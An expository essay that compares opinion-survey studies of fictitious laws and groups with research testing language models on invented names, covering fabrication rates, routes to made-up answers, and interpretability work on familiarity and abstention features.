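# What survey experiments on fictitious issues teach about testing language models with nonexistent entities

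## Invented laws in opinion surveys and invented entities in tests of language models

Opinion researchers sometimes ask people about laws, nationalities or public figures that do not exist, to learn how many will answer anyway and why. The practice goes back to the 1940s. AI researchers now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using made-up diseases, events and technical terms. Both kinds of test depend on an *invented item*, a name coined for the test so that nobody can know anything about what it appears to name.

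Perhaps the best-known survey question of this kind came from the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati, who asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they favoured repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research from that period, reports that about a third of the sample took a side anyway. Jung and Gonen (2026) put similar questions to language models using *PhantomBench*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented names. One question was "What was the location of the event 'Delta Air train crash'?", a name that a program had assembled from fragments of real ones. Google's Gemma 3 12B replied that the crash was also known as the North Tarrytown train disaster and occurred in North Tarrytown, New York.

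Bishop's question is a *fictitious-issue question*, which asks for an opinion on an invented law or issue. It measures how readily people give an opinion they cannot have, and researchers have mostly used the result to warn about polls on real issues. If a third of a sample will take sides on an act that never existed, some of the answers about obscure real bills presumably have no better basis. The train-crash question is a *false-premise probe*, which assumes something untrue, here that the crash happened, and asks for a detail. Jung and Gonen use such questions to test whether a model declines to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

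### From the Pireneans to the Metallic Metals Act

The earliest well-known study is *Problems in Prejudice* (1946) by the American psychologist Eugene Hartley. He asked college students how closely they would be willing to associate with members of a long list of national and ethnic groups, including three he had made up, the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians. (The last name resembles that of the Walloons, a real group in Belgium.) Many students rated the invented groups along with the rest. Smith's review treats such ratings as expressions of general tolerance or intolerance, which makes sense because a student who disliked foreigners could rate the Pireneans without knowing who they were.

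A year later, Sam Gill reported the story that made the method famous. He wrote in the magazine *Tide* that he had asked people about a "Metallic Metals Act", and that about 70 percent had picked one of the ready-made opinions he offered. According to Gizmodo's *The Metallic Metals Act Shows People Always Bluffed About Politics*, more than half wanted to leave the matter to the individual states, and only about 4 percent of those with an opinion thought the act "of no value at all". Stanley Payne retold the story in 1951 in *The Art of Asking Questions*, a handbook on question wording, and people long cited the 70 percent figure as a cautionary tale.

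Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two survey methodologists who looked into the story for a 1980 study, judged the figure apocryphal, and little surviving evidence contradicts them. As Gizmodo points out, Gill never said how he chose his respondents, how many there were, or how hard he pressed them to answer. Without these details, the 70 percent can't be interpreted. It could come from a national sample or from a few dozen passers-by who were pressed until they answered. At least one later retelling gives the figure as 60 percent.

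Schuman and Presser then ran the experiment properly, or nearly so. They asked a national sample about an Agricultural Trade Act and a Monetary Control Act, both of which were real pieces of legislation but so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, and somewhat under a third offered an opinion. Bishop's wholly invented act did about as well in Cincinnati. So Gill seems to have been right that people do this and wrong about how many, though with his methods unknown nobody can say how much of the gap came from the list of ready-made answers. Nor is a third a constant of human nature. When the polling firm YouGov put the Public Affairs Act to the British public decades later, 18 percent gave an opinion, split evenly between repeal and keeping it, as reported by Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

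Schuman, Presser and Bishop used the *split-ballot experiment*, which Gill did not. The researcher divides a sample at random and gives each half a different version of the question. One half might hear the plain question about the act, and the other half the same question with "or do you not have an opinion?" added. Since only chance decides who hears which version, the two halves should be similar in education, politics and everything else, and any difference in their answers too big to be due to chance must come from the wording. Comparing the two versions therefore begins to show what makes people answer, while a single percentage shows only that they will. Most of the survey evidence that bears on language models comes from such comparisons.

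### Nonattitudes and pseudo-opinions

Questions about invented laws became important because they bore on a larger dispute about whether ordinary voters have opinions on most issues. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. A great many had switched sides between interviews, yet the overall totals had barely moved, so any real changes of opinion must have cancelled out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which would be odd if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no position and chose more or less at random. He called this lack of a real opinion a *nonattitude*.

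His model had only two kinds of respondents, those with fixed views and those who answered at random, and it made a prediction he could check. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents hold a fixed view and the other 40 toss a coin at each interview. By the second interview, about 20 of the coin-tossers will have changed sides. The other 20 will have repeated their answers by luck and will look as steady as the 60. At the third interview, the 20 switchers' answers should show no correlation with their previous ones. The answers of the 80 who looked steady should show a correlation of about 0.75, the average of 60 people at one and 20 at zero. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the real answers matched the model's predictions almost perfectly. On the other questions, the fit was close but not exact.

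Critics thought Converse was blaming the public for the pollsters' failings. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and attributed most of the instability in the answers to the questions, because vague questions draw varying answers even from people whose views are stable. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart with repeated interviews, because researchers can observe only the answers and not the underlying opinions.

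Asking about an invented law, such as the Public Affairs Act, partly avoids this difficulty because no respondent has a settled view of it that a badly worded question could miss. Smith counts the fictitious-issue studies among the evidence that ordinary poll results include answers with no real opinion behind them, but notes that the studies do not support Converse's idea that such answers are random.

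A *substantive answer* takes a position or supplies content, unlike "don't know" or "never heard of it". Bishop called a substantive answer to a question about an invented or wholly unfamiliar issue a *pseudo-opinion*. A pseudo-opinion is an answer the interviewer records, whereas a nonattitude is a condition of the respondent. Someone who says "never heard of it" also has a nonattitude but reports it honestly. Smith fairly complains that Converse never made clear how empty a response has to be to count as a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions include people who have no idea what the question refers to, people who understand it but do not care, and apparently also people who form a sincere view on the spot.

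The term "pseudo-opinion" is easier to apply, because using it doesn't require knowing what the respondent was thinking. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair*, a short news item recalling Bishop's survey, attributes the answers to social pressure, which is only one of several explanations. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that people worked out what the question probably meant.

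### Why invented names suit language models

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text, then train it further to produce replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly. As the model generates a reply, no separate step looks up whether the Delta Air train crash took place. "North Tarrytown, New York" is the kind of text that tends to follow a question about where a train crashed, so the model may give that answer even if there was no crash.

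The desirable reply is an *abstention*: the model declines to supply content because it does not know the item or doubts that it exists. In practice abstentions are a mixed bag. Jung and Gonen sorted them into five kinds:

- admitting uncertainty
- offering information about something with a similar name, on the assumption of a typing error
- asking for more context
- breaking the name into parts and guessing at a meaning
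- declining to give the requested detail while still treating the thing as real

The last of these would be odd to count as a success on an invented item, because answering that the crash has no recorded location still implies that the crash happened.

Researchers use invented names because they make fabrication easy to identify. To mark an answer about a real but little-known battle, a grader needs a reliable account of the battle, which may not be available. An invented battle has no facts to report, so any date or place given for it is wrong. Jung and Gonen could therefore have another language model mark each reply by deciding only whether it abstains. The *fabrication rate*, which Jung and Gonen call the hallucination rate, is the share of questions about invented items that get a substantive answer. Among the six small, freely downloadable models they ran on the whole collection, this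 rate ranged from 7.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

Yes-or-no marking misses false claims in answers that count as abstentions, so a model with a low fabrication rate can still make up a fair amount about related matters. Asked about the train crash, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be any well-documented event of that name, but then described a derailment near Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related matters. Of those 23, 11 contained something false or non-existent.

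### Where the comparison is loose

A result of one third means different things in the two fields. A survey asks each of many people the question once, so the result means that a third of them gave that answer. A fabrication rate of one third usually describes a single model's answers about thousands of names. That model might fabricate about nearly every invented conference and hardly any invented disease. It can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and a pollster who interviews each person only once can't observe that kind of variation.

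A split-ballot survey has to give its two wordings to different people, because anyone who has just heard that "no opinion" is an acceptable answer will carry the hint into the next question. A model can start each conversation with no trace of the previous one, so an experimenter can put both wordings about the same item to the same model and compare the replies directly. However, Jung and Gonen chose their 23 models for popularity, size and speciality, so their results do not generalise to language models as a whole in the way that results from a well-drawn national sample generalise to a country.

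The pressure to answer also comes from different sources. Converse, who had worked as an interviewer, recalled respondents who made it fairly plain that they were answering out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. A tactful interviewer can relieve some of that social pressure. For a model, which has no reputation to protect, the pressure comes from training and grading. Jung and Gonen cite research that ties fabrication to training procedures that encourage an answer even when the model is uncertain. Changing the wording alters how people respond and may alter how a model does, but similar effects would not show similar causes. Some models can also search the web, which survey respondents cannot do. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots that search before answering often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing.

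Surveys mostly ask for opinions, such as whether people favour the invented law, while model tests mostly ask for facts, such as what the invented thing is, or when or where it happened. This difference matters because an opinion can be sincere even when it rests on very little information. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage on principle, with no idea what the wage currently is. Similarly, someone who wants to repeal the Public Affairs Act because Washington passes too many laws has said something true about their politics, even though the act doesn't exist. A made-up factual answer such as "North Tarrytown" has no comparable defence.

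Smith reports that people typically say "don't know" much more often to questions of knowledge than to questions of opinion, and suggests that this is because a wrong guess at a fact can expose the guesser's ignorance. In a Gallup survey he cites, 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but 25 percent did not know whether it was balanced at the time. The third of respondents who took sides in Cincinnati are therefore probably a poor guide to how people would handle the factual questions that models get. If asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, many of them would likely have said they had no idea.

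## Why people give opinions on things that do not exist

A third of Bishop's respondents took sides on the Public Affairs Act, and the simplest explanation is that they were guessing. Converse had proposed much the same about answers on real issues more than a decade earlier, and other researchers have argued with him ever since. Asking about invented laws turned out to be a fairly good way to test how far he was right.

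### Converse's coin-tossers

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that about 65 percent of people took the same side on a typical policy question in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had tossed a coin. His "black and white" model, in which people either hold a fixed opinion or answer at random, produces this figure if 30 percent have a fixed opinion. All of them repeat their answer, and half of the other 70 percent repeat theirs by luck, which adds up to 65 percent. On this reading, fewer than a third of the people who answer a poll question about a live political issue might have a real opinion on it.

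Two interviews can't show whether this is right because, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out, real changes of mind and random ones look the same at that stage. Converse therefore needed the third interview, in 1960, to test the model. He picked the question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, which he expected to fit the model best because it was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little in the news of those years was likely to convert anyone. The model predicted that the 1958 and 1960 answers would have a correlation of 0.00 for people who had switched sides between the first two interviews and 0.47 for people who had given the same answer in both. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

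That is a remarkable fit, but it comes from only one of the eight questions, the one Converse thought most favourable. On the others, the switchers' answers were not quite random. He gave 0.07 and 0.35 as an example of what the two correlations might be, and attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who really had changed their minds. He admitted that no mathematical test could settle this, because once the data depart from the pure model, many other models fit them too.

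### Blaming the questions

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) proposed one of these other models, in which each recorded answer is a real opinion plus some error caused by a vague question. If nobody changes their mind in four years and the error is random and about the same size each time, the correlation between two interviews will be equally low whether they are two or four years apart. This is because only the error lowers the correlation, and the error doesn't build up over time. Converse had inferred his coin-tossers from this same flat pattern.

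Converse anticipated this objection. He argued that a bad question should confuse everyone, but in his model the same question was perfectly reliable for some people and useless for others. He also searched the interviews for people who had raised a subject without prompting. Their answers on that subject were much more stable than other people's and came closer to the stability of party loyalties, which hardly changed. Achen took a different approach and found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public split between people who are informed and people who guess.

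Converse concedes more in an endnote to his essay than in the main text. He wrote that, on the issues that did not fit his model exactly, the data were compatible with a population spread over the whole range from firm to undecided, with no separate class of guessers. He rejected the rival explanation only on power and housing, where it would require one group with very firm views and another perfectly balanced between yes and no, with nobody in between. He found that absurd.

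Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, attacked the model a year before Achen. They treated each answer as a sample from a stable attitude, with moods, company and clumsy answer categories making the answers vary, so they rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes. Even Achen, who broadly agreed with them, called their statistical methods idiosyncratic and thought that some of their results could count against them. Tom Smith, who wrote the 1981 review of this research, had a more basic complaint. If a researcher assumes that a stable attitude lies behind changeable answers, any change will look like noise, and it is hard to see what could show that somebody had no attitude.

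The argument is still going. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same question twice in a single survey, a few questions apart. Most of the questions offered a choice between two candidates or policies, each described by a list of features. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people changed their answer. On the black-and-white model, 46 percent of people would have had to be answering at random. Hardly anyone can have learned anything relevant in those few minutes, and people don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

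Jenke and King also compared the original wording of four questions from a long-running American election survey with improved versions. The improvements made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers, which counts against Achen's explanation. But Jenke and King do not think that missing opinions explain the changes either, and attribute much of the switching to randomness in human choice. If they are right, a changed answer is weak evidence that someone had no opinion, because a person can have one and still answer differently five minutes later.

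### Three routes to an answer

Since nobody can already have a view of an invented law, what needs explaining is where the answers come from. Smith describes three routes:

- *Mistaken identity*: the respondent honestly confuses the invented thing with a real one, as a student in Hartley's study might have taken the Wallonians for the Walloons.
- *Imputed meaning*: the respondent has never heard of the thing but assumes that it is real, and works out what it probably is from the name, the rest of the question and their own general outlook.
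- *Disguised ignorance*: the respondent assumes that the thing is real, has no idea what the question means, and picks an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know".

Disguised ignorance is roughly what Converse described, with people answering as if they were tossing a coin. Smith warns that the three routes overlap and that there may be others. For example, all three assume that the respondent believes the thing exists, which leaves out anyone who suspects it doesn't and answers anyway.

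His example of imputed meaning is the Monetary Control Act, the obscure but real American law in Schuman and Presser's survey. Many of the people who favoured it, he suggests, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. I am in favour of measures that bring down inflation.
2. The Monetary Control Act is a measure to bring down inflation.
3. So I am in favour of the Monetary Control Act.

The logic is valid, and the first premise is true if the respondent wants lower inflation. The second premise is false because the act was about regulating banks. The respondent had inferred from the word "monetary" that it was about inflation. The pollster therefore recorded a sincere opinion about inflation as an opinion about bank regulation. A respondent could have guessed correctly that this act was about banks, but no guess about the Public Affairs Act could have been right, because that act did not exist.

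The routes should produce different patterns in the data. People who answer blindly will give answers unrelated to their other views, apart from habits such as preferring whatever looks positive or safe. People who impute a meaning will answer in line with their views on related things. According to Sturgis and Smith, Schuman and Presser found that opinions on their two acts were associated with confidence in the government. Their respondents' stray remarks during the interviews also showed that they thought the questions were about something real.

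Smith concludes from such evidence that many of the answers come from imputed meaning and few from mistaken identity. It is harder to say how many people answer blindly. A correlation between the answers and confidence in the government shows that some respondents had something in mind, but many others could have been guessing, because guesses would only have weakened the correlation.

Imputed meaning also limits Converse's method of repeating a question across interviews. Someone who thinks of inflation whenever they hear "Monetary Control Act" may well give the same answer every time, and so look just like a person with a settled view of the act. Smith expects answers about invented issues to show some of this consistency, so repeating the question is not enough to expose them. Likewise, repeated runs may not expose a language model that gives the same account of an invented disease each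 time.

### Two bills that were never before Parliament

Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) borrowed the names of Schuman and Presser's two acts for a survey in Britain, where neither act existed. In August 2006 they placed their questions at the start of a regular face-to-face survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI, which aimed to interview ten people in each of 210 parliamentary constituencies. Interviewers told each person that Parliament was considering a bill, named as either the Monetary Control Bill or the Agricultural Trade Bill, and asked how far they supported or opposed it. The answer card had five points, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. The card did not offer "don't know", but interviewers accepted that answer from anyone who volunteered it.

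The experiment used a two-by-two design that randomly varied which bill people heard about and whether they rated their interest in politics before or after the question on the bill. Everyone had already said how they would vote and how self-confident they were, and they all took a three-question quiz on politics at the end.

Fifteen percent of British respondents took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11 percent on the Agricultural Trade Bill. Both figures are far below the third of Americans who gave an opinion, but this does not necessarily mean that the British were less willing to give one. Between a fifth and a quarter of them chose a middle option, which the American questions had not offered, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that many did so to avoid admitting they had never heard of the bill. If the middle answers counted as opinions, both British figures would rise to about 35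 percent.

Supporters of the Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents two to one, while opinion on the Agricultural Trade Bill was evenly divided. Something in the names seems to have made the difference. Guessing can also produce a lopsided result, since Converse had allowed that people might answer as if tossing a biased coin, and a general habit of saying yes would bias answers toward support. But that habit should have helped both bills equally.

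Differences by party support are further evidence for this, though not very strong evidence. Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to favour the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith think that people connected it with aid and debt relief for poor countries, a prominent issue at the time that the left cared about. Labour supporters were less likely than others to favour the Monetary Control Bill, perhaps because it sounded like a squeeze on public finances, but this difference was not statistically significant.

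Nobody asked the respondents what they thought the bills were, so these explanations are speculative, as Sturgis and Smith say. The numbers are also small. If the survey reached its full 2,100 people, only about 115 took a side on the Agricultural Trade Bill, and the comparison between parties includes only a few dozen supporters of each.

The American studies had found pseudo-opinions to be more common among people with less education. In Britain, more surprisingly, education made no detectable difference, and the people who described themselves as most interested in politics were the most likely to give an opinion on a bill that didn't exist. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the interest scale multiplied the odds of taking a side by about 2.5. At that rate, if people at one level had a 5 percent chance of taking a side, those one step higher would have about a 12 percent chance,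 and those two steps higher about 25 percent.

Political knowledge had the opposite effect to political interest. People who did better on the quiz were less likely to take a side, clearly on the Agricultural Trade Bill but only marginally on the Monetary Control Bill. Sturgis and Smith had predicted these opposite effects, even though interest and knowledge normally go together. People who know a lot about politics are better placed to suspect that the bill does not exist, while people who think of themselves as political feel that they ought to have a view.

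The effect of question order fits this explanation. Interest in politics made more difference to whether people gave an opinion when they had rated their interest first, presumably because someone who has just claimed to follow politics closely is reluctant to admit having no opinion on the next question. This effect, too, was significant only for the Agricultural Trade Bill. Self-confidence made people more likely to answer, but only on the Monetary Control Bill.

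This sounds more like saving face than working out what a bill means, but both explanations can be true. Pride in being a political person may explain why someone answers at all, while the meaning they read into the bill explains which side they take. Researchers learn little about how people arrived at their answers if they only count the answers, or about how a language model arrived at its fabrications if they only measure the fabrication rate.

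The results also differed enough between the two bills that relying on a single invented item looks risky. Six respondent characteristics predicted who would take a side on the Agricultural Trade Bill, but only two did for the Monetary Control Bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people roughly agreed on what "agricultural trade" meant but interpreted "monetary control" in many different ways, which would have made patterns harder to detect. They could not test this explanation with only two bills.

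### What students took an "educational contribution" to be

In an earlier German experiment, researchers did ask people what they had in mind. Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991), in *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research*, studied how people make sense of ambiguous questions. Strack (1994) describes the procedure in detail in *Zur Psychologie der standardisierten Befragung*, a book on the psychology of surveys. The researchers gave 79 students a written questionnaire with a question about their view of an "educational contribution" for students (*Bildungsbeitrag*), which the conference of West German university rectors was supposedly considering. The term could mean money that students would pay or receive.

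Just before this question, some of the students estimated the yearly tuition fees at American universities, and the others estimated how much the Swedish government paid each student per month. German universities charged no fees at the time, so the prospect of fees was unwelcome and the prospect of a grant was pleasant. As Strack and colleagues expected, students asked about Swedish grants were more favourable to the educational contribution than students asked about American fees.

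A second questionnaire asked the students what the contribution was. Among those who had estimated American fees, about 90 percent of the relevant definitions described a fee. Among those who had estimated Swedish grants, 61 percent described a fee and 39 percent described financial support. (The 90 percent may be slightly off, since Strack also gives 20 percent for financial support in the American group, and the two figures total more than 100 percent unless some definitions counted twice.) A fee was therefore the more common reading whichever question came first. Students who took the contribution to be a grant also approved of it more.

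The sample was small, and the shift in approval just missed statistical significance. A second ambiguous question was whether to change the system of study and examinations. Students were more in favour if they had just considered whether their courses were too remote from practice than if they had just considered whether the courses were too easy. The two results were significant only when the researchers tested them together. The difference in the definitions is stronger and more direct evidence, because the students were saying what they had taken the words to mean.

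The question about examinations mentioned no invented plan, but its context appeared to have much the same effect. Strack concludes that context matters when a question is ambiguous, whether or not the thing it asks about exists. To the person answering, an "educational contribution" is unclear rather than fictitious. He compares it to asking Germans "Do you like Kohl?", where they would take "Kohl" to mean cabbage after a question about carrots, but Helmut Kohl, then the chancellor, after a question about another politician.

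He doesn't say how the earlier question affects answers. Estimating fees may have left the students thinking about fees, or they may have reasoned that neighbouring questions on a form probably concern the same subject. Either way, the result casts some doubt on the party differences in Britain, where interviewers had asked people how they would vote shortly before mentioning the bill. Some respondents may have interpreted the bill in party terms because the voting question had just made them think about parties.

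Strack also mentions invented subjects that leave little to interpret because they are clear but false statements. The question about where the Delta Air train crash took place is closer to this kind. Context probably has less influence on how people interpret such a question.

### The conversational objection and a reply

In *Judgement in a Social Context*, Schwarz (1993) used the German experiment to argue that researchers had misinterpreted people's answers about invented laws. He drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers normally try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and that listeners interpret them on that assumption. Asking about an educational contribution therefore implies that one exists.

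In everyday life, a listener who didn't recognise a term would ask what it meant. Survey interviewers have to treat everyone alike, so they may reply only "Whatever it means to you". Respondents then have to work out a meaning from the term and the questions around it, and once they have one, they may find it easy to give an opinion. In Schwarz's view, respondents are behaving sensibly, and it is the researcher who breaks the rules of conversation by asking a meaningless question where people expect meaningful ones.

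If he is right, people should stop treating the issue as real when they have reason to distrust the questioner. Schwarz cites experiments on eyewitness memory by Dodd and Bradshaw, in which misleading questions about a car accident distorted people's recollections when the questions came from the researcher, but not when people believed they came from the defendant's lawyer. This is good evidence that listeners rely on the questioner's good faith, but it supports the argument about invented laws only by analogy, because remembering an accident is a different task from judging a bill.

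In the British survey, interviewers told people who answered "don't know" that the bill was fictitious, but they did not tell people who had taken a side, because Sturgis and Smith thought the news would embarrass them. On Schwarz's account, though, those people had little to be embarrassed about, because they had trusted an interviewer who said that Parliament was considering a bill.

Trust can't be the whole explanation, however. Most people in Cincinnati and in Britain heard the same sort of question and presumably trusted the interviewer about as much as those who took a side, but did not take one themselves. Schwarz explains why it is reasonable to answer, but he explains less about why some people answer and others don't, or why an interest in politics makes so much difference.

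Sturgis and Smith accept that respondents look for a meaning, but deny that this makes the results harmless. Polls regularly ask about real policies that many people have never heard of, and respondents can treat these as they treated the invented ones, by connecting them to something familiar and answering about that. When they do, the published level of support for a bill mixes opinions about the bill with opinions about inflation, foreign aid or the government, and readers of the poll cannot separate them. Sturgis and Smith call such results "contaminated" and recommend giving people an explicit chance to say that they have no opinion when a subject is remote from most people's concerns.

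The reply holds even if Schwarz is right about the respondents, because a person can behave sensibly and still tell the pollster about the wrong thing. The amount of contamination on a given real issue is a separate problem. The 11 and 15 percent from Britain do not translate directly into a share of worthless answers in an ordinary poll, because some respondents will have read about a real bill or heard a politician discuss it.

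## How a language model comes to describe something that does not exist

Gemma 3 12B could have placed the Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown for several reasons. The name might have prompted text about a real accident. The model might have inferred a likely kind of event and place from the words "Delta", "train" and "crash". Or the choice of town might have been arbitrary, in which case another run could have produced a different one. These possibilities roughly match Smith's three routes for people: mistaken identity, imputed meaning and disguised ignorance. The third match is the loosest, because a model has no interviewer to hide its ignorance from and may simply have learned to guess.

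A single reply rarely shows which of these happened. Most of the evidence comes from comparing many replies or from altering a model's internal workings and seeing what changes.

### Real neighbours and suggestive names

PhantomBench included the invented term "deathinducing excitation". A model asked about it might instead describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. The reply could be entirely true of the real complex, but the user asked about something else and may well miss the switch.

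Jung and Gonen tried to find out how often models swap in a name with nearly the same spelling. Among the fabricated replies that never repeated the invented name exactly, 1,828 used a close variant of it. In 1,501 of these, the variant did not appear in the large collection of documents they used to check for existence, so the model had respelled one non-existent name as another. In the other 327, the variant did appear there. A hand check of 50 invented names from that group found that 20 had led the model to a different thing, 25 to the same thing under another spelling, and 5 were unclear. Confusion with a different thing that has a similarly spelled name therefore looks fairly rare. Looser matches, like the one with the protein complex, may be more common, but the automatic search was too error-prone to count them.

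"Entermolecule chemistry" is an example of imputed meaning. A program made the term by joining parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" and substituting the result for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". A chemist could guess that it concerns large molecules in the gut. A model can arrive at a similar definition because its training text contains both word parts near words about intestines and molecules. Jung and Gonen count a reply as an abstention if it presents this definition as a guess and as a fabrication if it states it as fact, even when the model reached the definition in the same way.

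If models build answers from the parts of a name, they should make up a meaning for an invented term more often than a date of origin, because words suggest a definition more easily than a date. On about a thousand invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fabricated answers to 37 percent of questions about meaning and 7 percent of questions about dates. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 26 and 1 percent. The gap could also arise because questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers, as Jung and Gonen suggest, and the figures fit both explanations.

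In all seven models compared, names that were more similar to the real concept behind them drew more fabrications. But the correlation was only about 0.2, so similarity poorly predicts whether a particular name will get a made-up answer. It also doesn't show which route led to the fabrication, because a close resemblance could cause a mix-up with the real concept or just make the name's meaning easier to guess.

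### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside the model

Both routes help to explain what a fabrication contains, but they leave open why the model supplies any content instead of abstaining. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the answer inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a tool that rewrites each list as a sum of a few *features* drawn from a stock of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. They then searched for features that tracked familiarity:

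1. They tested the model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between.
2. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on known names and how often on unknown ones, and took the difference.
3. They chose the features whose difference stayed large in all four categories, so that a feature that only worked for films would not qualify.

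One of the chosen features was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown names. The second was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a supposed Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", so it can respond to a name that differs from a famous one by only one letter or one word. Features of this kind were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

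To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was working. They replaced *x*, the list of numbers at some point in the text, with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. For comparison, they also changed randomly chosen features. When they turned up the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write in that direction, it declined far less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. In one example, though, it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player whom the model had otherwise declined to discuss. The 9-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but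 weaker effects.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, normally carry information from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names, and turning up the unknown-name feature made them give less weight to known names too.

These features track how familiar something is to the model, which is different from whether it exists. A city from a popular video game may be more familiar to a model than a real village. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by separating test statements with newly made-up names from those about places and diseases in existing fiction, which a model may have encountered in training. Only the newly made-up names test how a model handles something it has never encountered.

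### A default of declining

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude's default is to decline to answer, which its researchers had not expected. They traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name, and the model apologised that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply, and they seemed to switch on whenever a user asked the assistant anything. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

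When the researchers then turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. However, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have any interesting effect. The account is therefore probably broadly right but incomplete.

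The experiment does suggest how a model can come to fabricate an answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. With the Delta Air train crash, the name "Delta Air" may likewise be familiar enough to override the model's default of declining, so that it continues with whatever is most plausible. This is a guess, because Karpathy is a real person and the experiment did not test invented events.

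Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing invented items. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. For 64 pairs, they took the model's internal numbers at the end of each question and subtracted the average for the real names from the average for the fictional ones. This gave a direction pointing from "real" towards "fictional", which they added or subtracted while the model answered 128 new pairs.

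In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, adding the direction in some of the middle layers made the model abstain more often, including on questions about real things. Subtracting it made the model abstain less often on questions about fictional things. Random directions had no clear effect. Itai and colleagues also ran the interventions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Subtracting a second direction, calculated from harmful and harmless requests, also made Qwen3-4B abstain less on fictional names. One question asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Before the subtraction, the model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall any such character. Afterwards it named an actress, Emily Lacey, who was also made up. The subtraction gave the model no new information about the film, so weakening its general tendency to decline was apparently enough to produce the fabrication.

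The two directions overlap only partly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.19 at the layers where each worked best. The results come from two small models, and the test questions were built in the same way as the questions used to find the directions. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the direction represents.

All of these interventions affect whether a model answers, but they reveal much less about where the content of its answer comes from. In the British survey, too, what led people to answer differed from what led them to choose a particular side.

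### Models that agree about invented concepts

If a model makes up details at random, another model should rarely choose the same ones. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shared Imagination* with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, all released in 2023 or 2024. One model made up a concept, wrote a multiple-choice question about it as if it were real, and marked one of the four options as correct. Another model, or the same one in a new session, then tried to answer. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist in physics. The marked answer was the neutrino and the neutron.

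Each model wrote 40 questions on each of 17 college subjects, 8,840 in total. Half were *direct questions*, which the model wrote straight away. For the other half, the *context questions*, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then based a question on the paragraph. The answering model never saw the paragraph, and the options were shuffled.

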